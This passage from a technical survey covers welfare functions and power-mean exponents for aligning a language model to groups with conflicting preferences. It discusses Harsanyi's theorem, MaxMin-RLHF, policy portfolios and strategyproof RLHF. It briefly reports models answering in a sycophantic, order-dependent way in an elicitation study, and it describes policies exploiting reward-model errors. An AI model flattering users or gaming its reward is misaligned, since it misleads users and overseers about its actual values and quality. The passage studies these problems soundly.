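For exponents below 1, combining people's scores before averaging over chance never gives a higher value than combining them afterward. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. If we combine scores within each outcome, the flip is worth 5 at p = 1, 4 at p = 0.5 and 1 at minus infinity. If we combine expected utilities, it is worth 5 at every exponent.

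### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi used this difference to argue for utilitarianism. His 1953 and 1955 papers built a theory of social welfare on the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). The theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) has three premises.

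The first is that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and independence. Independence here means that if a person prefers lottery L to lottery M, they also prefer a coin flip between L and any third lottery N to a coin flip between M and N. This axiom about chances is different from the independence axiom for welfare functions, which is about unaffected people. A person who satisfies the axioms has a utility function U_i and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U_i.

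The second premise is that the group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms. The group therefore has a utility function W of its own and ranks lotteries by the expected value of W.

The third premise, Pareto indifference, connects the group to its members. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too.

From these premises it follows, in the statement of Mongin (1994), that

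W = a_1 U_1 + … + a_n U_n + b.

To see why, consider two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be as well. The group's valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on the list of expected utilities. Call this valuation F. A coin flip between lotteries with lists x and y has the list (x + y)/2, and because the group also maximizes expected utility, it values the flip at the average of F(x) and F(y). Hence

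F((x + y)/2) = (F(x) + F(y))/2,

and the same holds for every other probability.

With two people, suppose for simplicity that all the lists we need are available and that F(0, 0) = 0. Mixing (u_1, 0) with (0, 0) in different proportions shows that F(u_1, 0) is proportional to u_1, so we can write it as a_1 u_1. Likewise, F(0, u_2) = a_2 u_2. The list (u_1, u_2) lies halfway between (2u_1, 0) and (0, 2u_2), so

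F(u_1, u_2) = (2a_1 u_1 + 2a_2 u_2)/2 = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2.

The geometric mean fails this test. If the group's utility were the geometric mean, the coin flip would be worth 3 and a certain (5, 5) would be worth 5, although both people are indifferent between the two.

Pareto indifference alone allows zero or even negative weights. If we also require that a gain for one person at no cost to the others is an improvement, every weight is positive. Equal weights need a symmetry condition, which means little unless people's utilities share a unit. The theorem doesn't establish a common unit, since we can offset a change in one person's unit by changing their weight a_i.

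In work on RLHF, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify learning a population's average utility. The paper acknowledges a gap in this justification, because its utilities describe definite outcomes rather than lotteries. Unlike Harsanyi's utilities, Bradley–Terry utilities don't show which gambles between responses a person would accept.

### Risk aversion in the utilities

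The economist Amartya Sen doubted that the theorem has much to do with utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well the person's life goes. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

The objection affects which exponents Harsanyi's theorem permits. Suppose that 1, 4 and 9 measure well-being, and that both people are cautious and maximize the expected square root of their well-being. The coin flip gives each of them an expected square root of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and so does a guaranteed 4. Both people are now indifferent between the two, and so is a group that adds up their square roots. This group ranks definite outcomes by well-being exactly as the power mean with p = 0.5 does. The theorem therefore permits an exponent below 1 for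 well-being if the exponent reflects a caution that the people share.

But the group has to average the square roots over chance without first converting them back to the original units. Suppose a coin flip gives both people 1 or both people 9. The power mean with p = 0.5 is then 1 or 9, which averages to 5. Ranking by this average puts the flip above a certain (4, 4), although both people are indifferent between the two. So the root in the formula for M_p, which we can ignore when ranking definite outcomes, affects the ranking of lotteries.

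Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism. They begin with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assume that it can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This argument helps someone who already accepts utilitarianism for riskless options, but it gives a prioritarian no reason to accept that starting point.

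### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise. Suppose only one of two people can have some good, so the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two people have equal claims, the outcomes are equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that flipping a coin to decide who gets the good is exactly as good as giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the flip was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

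Whether the geometric mean agrees with Diamond depends on when we combine. If we combine within outcomes, both outcomes are worth 0, and so is the flip. If we combine expected utilities, the flip gives (0.5, 0.5) and is worth 0.5, so it ranks above either outcome, as Diamond says it should.

A utilitarian can reply that unfair treatment causes harms, such as resentment, and that the utilities should include them. Giving the good to the first person might then yield utilities of (1, −0.2). A utilitarian can also reply that flipping a coin guards against favouritism by the decision-maker. But neither reply helps if nobody will learn how the decision was made and there is no danger of favouritism.

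A more general reply is that the group faces the same choice again after the coin lands. If the coin favours the first person, the group can either give them the good or flip again. If a flip is always better than a certain award, the group should flip again each time, and it will never hand over the good. Diamond's defender can answer that the second person has already had a fair chance. This answer is sensible, but it makes the right decision depend on past chances.

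Fan and colleagues encounter a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts over many steps. An assistant that buys desserts for a household with conflicting tastes may need to remember who got their favourite last week. Past desserts are real benefits, though, unlike a lost coin flip, which gives the loser nothing.

### The dilemma for exponents below 1

If we combine utilities within each outcome, we can override a preference everybody shares. Both people prefer the flip between (1, 9) and (9, 1) to a certain (4, 4), but the geometric mean is higher for (4, 4). Fan and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, one policy yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and an alternative always yields slightly less than 0.5 for both users. They choose the alternative because they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode.

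If we combine expected utilities instead, we respect the unanimous preference but break the independence axiom for the group. By the geometric mean, (4, 4) is better than both (1, 9) and (9, 1). Independence then implies that (4, 4) is better than any lottery between those two, yet the group values the flip at 5 and (4, 4) at only 4. The group's plans are also unstable, because it would trade (4, 4) for the flip and then want (4, 4) back however the coin landed.

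The same dilemma arises for every exponent below 1. M_p(1, 9) is then less than 5, so we can replace the 4s with a number between M_p(1, 9) and 5 and repeat the argument. Only the average avoids this dilemma, as Harsanyi's theorem leads us to expect.

Prioritarians usually combine within outcomes. They deny that the unanimous preference for the flip is decisive, arguing that both people hold it only because neither knows who will lose. We already know that one of them will end up with 1 and will then wish we had chosen (4, 4).

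This defence is persuasive for our example, but following the rule can also mean overriding someone's preference where there is no such conflict. Suppose only one person is affected, and they can choose between a guaranteed utility of 4.5 and a coin flip between 1 and 9. They prefer the flip because its expected utility is 5. A prioritarian who averages the logarithms of utility, as the case p = 0 suggests, would impose the 4.5, because the flip's average logarithm is log 3, which is less than log 4.5.

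Averaging the geometric mean itself avoids this when there is only one person, since the mean of a single utility is that utility. But suppose there is also a bystander whose utility is 4 whatever happens. The flip then gives geometric means of 2 and 6, which average 4, and the certain option gives √(4.5 × 4) ≈ 4.24. Because of the bystander, the rule picks the certain option, again going against the preference of the only person with anything at stake.

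### Geometric utilitarianism

Writers on the online forum LessWrong have developed geometric utilitarianism, which takes the other side of the dilemma. It recommends maximizing a weighted geometric mean of people's expected utilities and rejects the idea that a group must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

The main argument for the view is that maximising a weighted sum cannot favour compromise when trade-offs are linear. Suppose Alice and Bob each get one unit of utility per dollar and have to divide $100. With equal weights, every division has the same weighted sum. If Alice's weight is even slightly larger, maximising the sum gives her everything. Maximising a geometric mean with weights w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob gives Alice 100w dollars, so equal weights divide the money equally, and a small change in the weights moves only a little money.

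The same calculation applies to a prize that cannot be divided, with probabilities in place of dollars. If Alice's weight is 0.6, she gets a 60% chance of the prize. This works only because we take the geometric mean of expected utilities. In each outcome somebody has zero utility, so if we took the geometric mean within each outcome and then averaged over outcomes, every lottery would score zero.

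Defenders add that a group formed by voluntary agreement must offer each member something. In the $100 example, no choice of weights guarantees that maximizing the weighted sum will produce a division that both Alice and Bob would accept. One can then read Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result, because group preferences that satisfy his premises cannot represent this kind of negotiated compromise.

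The argument is better as an account of bargaining than of welfare. People can refuse to join a coalition, but somebody affected by a language model may never have had a say in its training. The intuition in favour of equal division may also be about money rather than utility. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which discusses how an AI system should combine people's values, warns against applying intuitions about sharing goods to utility and recommends giving up any that conflict with Harsanyi's axioms.

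Efficiency isn't a reason to prefer the geometric mean to the sum either. If an outcome with positive utilities u_i maximizes a sum with weights a_i, it also maximizes a geometric mean with weights proportional to a_i u_i. So almost any efficient choice can be described after the fact as maximizing either one. The two approaches differ only once we fix the weights in advance, and the geometric mean also needs a zero point for each person.

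Geometric utilitarianism is easy to confuse with a proposal to take the geometric mean over chance. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* tests that proposal with a choice between two lotteries for the last 1,000 people on earth. Lottery A has a 51% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, while lottery B saves 500 people chosen at random. The geometric mean of lives saved over chance is 0 for A and 500 for B, so the proposal favours B. Geometric utilitarianism favours A, because each person's chance of surviving is 0.51 under A and 0.5 under B. The preference for B comes from caution about the fate of the whole group, not from concern about inequality between its members.

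### The game behind the veil of ignorance

Another defence of unequal weighting starts from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins turns this into a game. A player called the Dæmon chooses a world, which is a list s of its inhabitants' utilities. A second player, the Angel, then decides which inhabitant the Dæmon becomes. The Angel wants the Dæmon to do badly and picks the worst-off person, so the Dæmon does best by choosing the world with the highest minimum utility.

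Weakening the Angel gives milder rules. Let the Angel choose probabilities w_i of becoming each person, but only from a permitted set 𝒲. The Dæmon can then count on

min over w in 𝒲 of (w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n).

If 𝒲 contains only equal probabilities, the result is the average. If the Angel must give each person at least a fraction γ of their normal probability, the result is γ times the average plus 1 − γ times the minimum. For (10, 10, 10, 1) and γ = 0.5, this is 4.375, halfway between the average of 7.75 and the minimum of 1. If the Angel has a fixed list of probabilities and can only decide who gets which, the result is a generalized Gini function, because the Angel gives the largest probability to the worst-off person.

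The caution has a practical meaning when a developer trains a model without knowing the mix of people who will use it, or deploys it in regions with different populations. The Dæmon's guaranteed payoff is then a lower bound on average utility for every mix in 𝒲.

Cousins obtains power means by changing what the players want, not by restricting the Angel in this way. In one version, the Dæmon values becoming a person with utility u at u^p for positive p, log u for p = 0, or −u^p for negative p. But if the utilities already reflect people's attitudes to risk, as Harsanyi's do, this adds a second layer of caution that still needs a justification.

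In another version, the Dæmon is selfish and the Angel wants the world with the highest power mean. For p > 0 and equal weights, Cousins has the Angel choose probabilities proportional to s_i^(p−1) and concludes that the Dæmon will maximize M_p. This doesn't work as stated once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. With p = 0.5, the world (1, 9) gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and an expected payoff of 3, so the Dæmon would rather build (3.5, 3.5). But (1, 9) has the higher power mean, with an M_0.5 of 4 compared to 3.5.

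The conclusion still holds if the Angel uses other probabilities. A power mean always lies between the lowest and highest utility, so the Angel can choose probabilities that make the Dæmon's expected payoff equal to it. For (1, 9), these are 5/8 and 3/8. However, this method works for any mean between the lowest and highest utility, so this version of the game shows how an Angel could enforce a power mean but gives no reason to prefer it to other such means.

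### Combining people's rewards in training

Training methods differ in where they put the combination. Park and colleagues combine people's rewards for each response and then maximize the expected value of the result. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, first compute each party's expected reward under the policy,

V_m(π) = E[R_m(x, y)],

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's responses. They then apply a power mean to V_1, …, V_M, and they prove bounds on how much welfare the learned policy loses.

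With the three responses from our example and p = 0, combining the rewards for each response favours always answering with (4, 4), while combining expected rewards favours an even mixture of (1, 9) and (9, 1). Zhong and colleagues restrict their main analysis to deterministic policies, which give one fixed response to each prompt and so can't use that mixture on a single prompt. But if two prompts are equally common, a deterministic policy can give the first party its favourite response on one and the second party its favourite on the other, for expected rewards of (5, 5).

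Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the bad outcomes. Someone who asks hundreds of minor questions gets close to the average score per answer, but someone who asks a single question about a serious illness gets either a 1 or a 9, and the average describes only their prospects before they get the answer.

Combining rewards for each response also makes training easier, because it produces one number per response, which ordinary RLHF and best-of-n can use directly. Combining expected rewards requires information about the whole policy, because the marginal weight on each party's reward depends on V_1, …, V_M and changes as the policy improves. If two parties' expected rewards are currently 2 and 8, the geometric mean gives the first party's reward four times as much weight as the second's on every response, including responses the first party already likes.

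In tasks with many steps, combining before averaging can instead be harder than combining after. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with nearly the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally hard, even in small, deterministic environments. Their proof uses an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time, which turns the task into an allocation problem known to be hard. Maximizing the Nash welfare of expected rewards is tractable in the same setting, because a policy can randomize over who gets an item.

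### The least favourable reward model

An ensemble presents the same choice between two formulas. We can take the minimum score for each response and maximize its average, or we can compute each model's average score for the policy and maximize the lowest of these:

E[min_i r_i(x, y)] or min_i E[r_i(x, y)].

The first formula never gives a larger value than the second. Suppose two reward models give three responses the scores (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4, 4). The first formula is highest for the response with (4, 4), and the second is highest for an even mixture of the other two, which scores 5 on average under each model.

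The dilemma about unanimous preferences doesn't arise for reward models, because they have no interests that a rule could override. The right formula depends on how the models go wrong. If one of the two is right about every response and we don't know which, the mixture has an expected quality of 5. Taking the minimum for each response is then too pessimistic, because that means relying on the first model for one response and the second model for the other.

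But if each model overrates particular responses, both low scores can be right. Both responses might have a true quality of 1, with the second model overrating the first response and the first model overrating the second response. The mixture still scores 5 under both models, but its true quality is 1. A policy can exploit errors in this way whenever different models overrate different responses. Taking the minimum score for each response before averaging prevents this in the example.

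Free constants also behave differently in the two formulas. Park and colleagues subtract the expected reward of a reference policy from that of the trained policy. If we do this for each reward model before taking the lowest average, any constant C_i(x) cancels, because it adds the same amount to both terms. If we instead take the minimum for each response, we have to fix the constants before comparing the scores.

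Conflicting preferences and uncertain estimates can also occur together, and Zhong and colleagues handle them in separate parts of one objective. They estimate a set of plausible reward functions for every party and choose the policy that maximizes

min over plausible rewards of W(V_1(π), …, V_M(π)).

The welfare function W determines how much the worst-off party counts, and the outer minimum protects against errors in the estimated rewards. With more data, the plausible sets shrink and the outer minimum matters less, but the exponent in W does not change.

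## Choosing an exponent when the scores belong to different people

To train one language model for several groups of people, a developer has to estimate how much each group values each response, choose a welfare function, and train the model to raise welfare. The developer sets the exponent when choosing the welfare function, but the exponent also affects how much data the estimates need.

### Learning a reward for each group

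Learning separate rewards requires a record of who made each comparison. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size and three responses. One group gives the responses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. If we pool the comparisons, each response wins half the time against each of the others, so the data don't show that the middle response is a compromise. If we keep track of the groups, both the geometric mean and the minimum select the middle response, because each of the others gives one group a reward of zero. The average still ties all three, so in this example the record helps identify the compromise only if the exponent is below 1.

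A single comparison per person isn't enough, because it doesn't show how strongly the person prefers the response they chose. Halpern and colleagues describe two richer kinds of evidence. People can pick the best of three responses, which under some assumptions identifies nearly everything needed for a welfare function. Developers can also record how long people take to choose, which gives information about the strength of their preferences.

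Zhong and colleagues assume that each party's reward is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and response:

R_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C_0.

The method also assumes that the parties' weight vectors θ_m lie in a common r-dimensional space, with r much smaller than d. Data from all M parties then help to locate this space, and each party's own data only have to determine where its vector lies in that space. The method then chooses a policy under the least favourable plausible rewards, as described in the previous section.

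With n comparisons per party, the welfare of this policy falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a constant times

C* · √[(r² + d r² log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n],

with probability at least 1 − δ. C* is smaller when the data cover the kinds of response that the best policy gives. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and additional parties share the cost of learning the common space. The bound is the same for the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of welfare function mainly determines which social criterion the policy serves, and has little effect on how hard the rewards are to learn.

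That conclusion depends on C_0, a constant that the data cannot determine. Zhong and colleagues set it high enough to keep every party's expected reward above zero, and they acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. A large C_0 makes Nash welfare behave more like the average, as adding 100 to every score did earlier. It also keeps the expected rewards away from zero, where Nash welfare is hardest to estimate.

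In a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine responses per prompt, half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The joint method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than estimating each party's reward separately or fitting one pooled reward. It did so at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons, even when the pooled model gave each party the same total weight. The simulated rewards had the shared structure that the joint method assumes, which gave it an advantage over separate estimates.

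### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to language models. They prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when it gets a policy trained on one pooled reward instead of a policy trained for it alone. The bound is higher for groups that are small or have unusual preferences. They call this an impossibility result, but their method can't remove the loss either, because a single model can't be the ideal policy for groups that want different things.

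MaxMin-RLHF can group users without group labels, as long as the data shows which comparisons came from the same user. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its users and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During policy training, it estimates the current policy's average reward for each group and updates the policy to raise the lowest of these averages, with a KL penalty.

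Because Bradley–Terry rewards have free constants, a group whose reward model happens to have a low one could look worst off throughout training.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

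The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 imitated 60 users from two groups with different preferences, and the clustering step put every user in the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on mixtures of the two groups in different proportions. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

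They then trained policies for three pairs of groups. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy over the original model. The second number in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 mixture.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
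| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The users for MaxMin-RLHF were evenly divided, so the policies trained on equal groups are the closest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points over those policies. With only 50 test prompts, differences of this size may be due to chance.

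Both groups did better with MaxMin-RLHF in all three pairs, so taking the minimum doesn't seem to have helped one group by hurting the other. Having two accurate reward models may explain most of the gain. Testing this would require training a policy on the average of the same two rewards, but the baselines all use a single reward model. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable in training and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning.

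*GTAlign* compares different ways of combining the same scores. It trained models on the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone, a linear combination of the two, and their geometric mean. The geometric mean gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. But *GTAlign* defines social welfare as the geometric mean, so this model was trained on the measure used to judge it. The model's better results on measures of Pareto efficiency, which held in most settings, are more convincing.

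The two parties in *GTAlign* are a user and the model, so the result is weak evidence about users who disagree. A more direct test of the exponent would keep several groups' reward models fixed, train a policy at each of several exponents, and measure the average score and the worst group's score.

### Inferring the exponent from judgements

One way to choose an exponent is to ask people which outcomes they think are better. Suppose someone compares the earlier lists A = (10, 10, 10, 1), B = (6, 6, 6, 6) and C = (8, 8, 8, 3), and their judgements follow a power mean. If they rank C above A, their exponent is below about 0.3. If they also rank C above B, it is above about −0.44.

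Pardeshi and colleagues work out how many judgements such an inference needs. They imagine a policy maker, such as a health official deciding whether to close schools, and assume we know how each option affects each of d people. If the official rates the welfare of each option with a number, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't increase with d. A higher exponent never lowers a power mean, so each rating narrows the range of exponents that fit. If the official only compares pairs of options, the number of examples needed grows with log d, because the preferred option can switch several times as p changes, though only a limited number of times.

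If we also have to learn how much weight the official gives each person, the number of ratings or comparisons we need grows with d log d. If the official answers a random share ρ of the comparisons wrongly, we need 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons, or about six times at ρ = 0.3.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from a nonprofit that distributes donated food among hundreds of organizations. Earlier research had estimated the utility functions of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients. The researchers chose an exponent, generated noisy judgements from it, and tried to recover it. The estimates were close when the judgements were ratings and the true exponent was 2.72, and they improved with more data and less noise. They varied more when the judgements were comparisons and the true exponent was −1.62, perhaps because changing a negative exponent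 has less effect on the predictions. This imprecision may not matter much if the same option wins across the whole range of estimates. Because the judgements were simulated, the test doesn't show whether real officials follow any power mean.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose each question in light of the previous answers. They work with losses, so the exponent runs from 1 (utilitarian) to infinity (egalitarian). To see how such a question works, suppose half the population could lose 1 unit each while the others lose nothing, or everyone could lose x. The power mean of the uneven losses is

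(½ · 1^p + ½ · 0^p)^(1/p) = 2^(−1/p),

which is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.71 at p = 2 and 0.93 at p = 10. Someone who would rather have everyone lose 0.8 must have an exponent above about 3.1. The next question can use a higher x, and a few more answers narrow the range considerably.

Exponents of 50 and 60 give almost the same results, while 1 and 2 do not, so the search shouldn't simply halve the range of exponents. Becquey and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two exponents by the largest difference between the power means they give for any outcome. Their method needs at most ten questions on average to get within 0.0001 on this measure, and never more than 25.

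Becquey and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two versions of Llama, with 100 runs from each end of the range. In a dilemma about disaster relief, all four models appeared roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, but tended to appear more egalitarian when it started at infinity. The method therefore didn't find a stable exponent for these models. The researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want, and suggest mixing in random dilemmas so that the first questions don't steer the later answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

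An inferred exponent may also reflect doubts about the utility scale instead of concern for the worse off (see the section on welfare axioms). If people's judgements imply different exponents, we also need a way to combine the exponents.

### A few policies for every exponent

A developer can compare the policies that are best under different exponents without first choosing an exponent. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small portfolio of policies that covers every exponent from minus infinity to 1. For each of these exponents, some policy in the portfolio must achieve at least a share α, such as 90%, of the best possible welfare.

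For N groups, the algorithm starts at

p_0 = −ln N / ln(1/α),

which is about −13 for four groups and α = 0.9. At this exponent, a power mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, by the bound derived earlier. The best policy for p_0 is therefore good enough for every lower exponent as well.

The algorithm then works upwards through the exponents. Suppose a policy is best at exponent p, and its welfare there is at least α times the best welfare achievable at some higher exponent b. The policy is then good enough at every exponent from p to b, because raising the exponent never lowers its welfare, and the best achievable welfare in this range is never higher than it is at b. The algorithm finds such a b by repeatedly halving an interval, adds the best policy for b to the portfolio, and continues from b until the exponent reaches 1.

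The portfolio stays small because every new starting point below 1 raises the best achievable welfare by a factor of at least 1/√α. The total increase cannot exceed κ, the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, so the number of policies grows only with ln κ / ln(1/α). With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, there are at most 44 policies. The guarantee holds whether we combine the groups' rewards before or after averaging over chance, but it requires positive rewards and weakens as the lowest reward approaches zero.

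If A, B and C are the available policies and α = 0.9, the algorithm starts with B, whose power mean is 6 at every exponent. B's mean is at least 90% of the best mean until the best mean passes 6.67, near p = 0.41, where A is the best policy. The portfolio is therefore A and B, and at every exponent one of them comes within about 5% of the best mean. The portfolio leaves out C because C never beats the better of A and B by much, although a committee that saw all three might well have chosen C.

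In tests, Kim and colleagues needed far fewer policies than the bound allows. For each portfolio, the table gives the share of the best welfare it achieved at its worst exponent. The last column gives the results for the best policies at randomly chosen exponents.

| Task | Policies | Portfolio | Random exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 |
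| | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 |
| Health workers' calls to mothers in India | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Taxi serving four routes | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

The taxi results were less regular than they appear in the table. A portfolio of eight policies achieved only 0.87, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training.

Finding the portfolio can take a lot of computation. For the four disaster-aid policies, the algorithm had to search for the best policy for a given exponent 43 times. A faster version, which tries the middle of whichever interval seems worst covered, needed only four searches and achieved 0.921. In all three tasks, the algorithm chose from a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained. None of the tests involved large language models, for which each of those 43 searches might require a separate training run.

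Someone still has to choose a policy from the portfolio, but a health organization can compare three policies by their effects on older and less educated mothers more easily than it can say whether its exponent is −2 or 0.5.

### Arguing for a value from principle

Of the arguments in earlier sections, Harsanyi's theorem favours p = 1, the view that people's units cannot be compared favours p = 0, and the axioms about zero divide the rest of the range. Cousins offers these axioms as a guide to choosing a welfare function but doesn't claim that mathematics can identify the right one, since people's values differ.

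Which axioms are plausible depends on the application. If a score of zero means dangerous medical advice that the developer can prevent, an exponent at or below 0 is reasonable. If one group will score near zero whatever the developer does, perhaps because the model has seen very little of that group's language, a positive exponent is better. If the groups disagree only about tone and length, the worst outcome is a slightly annoying answer, so there is less reason to use anything other than the average.

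Principles therefore work best for narrowing the range of exponents. A portfolio of policies for the remaining exponents can show whether the choice between those exponents matters. If it does, people can judge the policies directly.

### How much data an exponent needs

A small error in a utility near zero can greatly change welfare when p is close to 0. Suppose a group with 10% of the weight has a true utility of 0, everyone else has a utility of 1, and we estimate the small group's utility as 0.001.

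| Exponent p | True welfare | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.816 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.501 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.061 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| −∞ | 0 | 0.001 |

At p = 0, an error of a thousandth in one group's utility can change welfare by half. If a group with weight 0.1 has utility 0 and everyone else has utility 1, welfare is 0, but estimating the group's utility as 0.001 raises welfare to 0.001^0.1 ≈ 0.5. The error is larger for smaller groups, because the group's weight is the exponent and a smaller exponent brings the result closer to 1.

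Cousins uses this to bound the amount of data needed. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each estimate is off by at most ε, Nash welfare can be off by up to ε^w, where w is the smallest group's weight. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound on the welfare error takes 2^(2/w) times as much data. That is 16 times as much for two equal groups, and about a million times as much if the smallest group's weight is 0.1. Halving the bound for the average takes only four times as much.

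For exponents between 0 and 1, the corresponding factor is 2^(2/p), or 16 at p = 0.5. For negative exponents the factor is again four, but the error can start out up to w^(−1/|p|) times as large as ε. With w = 0.1, this multiplier is 100 at p = −0.5, 10 at p = −1 and only 1.26 at p = −10. The power mean is therefore easier to estimate with a strongly negative exponent than with one just below zero.

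These are worst cases. If every group's utility is well above zero and the groups' utilities are similar, all power means behave much like the average and are about as easy to estimate. This is why Zhong and colleagues can use the constant C_0 to prove the same rate for all three welfare functions. But the constant also removes some of the priority for the worst-off that motivated the low exponent.

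Cousins warns that a model trained on a poor welfare estimate may overfit to disadvantaged groups' data and then perform badly for those groups when deployed. The obvious remedy is to collect more data from them. A developer who doesn't know how much to collect can keep multiplying the sample size by a fixed factor, such as two, until the estimate is precise enough, which adds little to the total cost. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect, based on the quality of each user type's preference labels.

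The average is easy to estimate partly because small groups have so little influence on it. If a group has 1% of the weight, neither its actual welfare nor an error in estimating that welfare affects the average much.

### Extreme and misreported preferences

Under the minimum, one group can determine the whole policy. Suppose no policy can raise one group's reward above 2, while all the others could go from 5 to 9. MaxMin-RLHF keeps training on the first group's reward because it remains the lowest, and the other groups gain only by accident. Leximin, or a finite negative exponent, would still count the other groups' gains when the worst-off group can't be helped. One could also measure each group's reward relative to the highest reward it could get, but this changes the zero or unit and would need its own justification.

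The group with the lowest reported reward may also be exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the policy. One of its examples has two annotators and two possible responses. The first response is worth 0.5 to each annotator, and the second is worth 0.75 to Annotator 1 and nothing to Annotator 2.

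| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0 |
| Rewards after Annotator 1 misreports | 0 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0 |

With honest reports, Response 1 has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If Annotator 1 claims that Response 1 is worthless, Response 2 has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.5, and Annotator 1 gains 0.25. Response 1 also has the higher minimum with honest reports, and the same lie produces a tie at 0. If Annotator 1 instead gives Response 1 a negative reward, Response 2 has the higher minimum, so an annotator can also gain under the minimum by appearing to be the person who would be worst off.

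Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that people can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Zhong and colleagues. They show that under the utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method, a single dishonest annotator can reduce average welfare almost to zero even when a nearly ideal policy is available. The annotator does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They do not prove an equally severe result for the minimum, so it is unclear which rule is more vulnerable.

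A method is strategyproof if it prevents all such manipulation, so that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Building on a classic theorem about voting, Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a strategyproof method must always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two responses. In the worst case, with k annotators, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

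They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then takes the median estimate for each feature, with some caution for uncertainty. Someone whose value is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. The method also assumes, roughly, that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others. Under this assumption, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more data, and average welfare approaches the optimum as both the data per annotator and the number of annotators grow.

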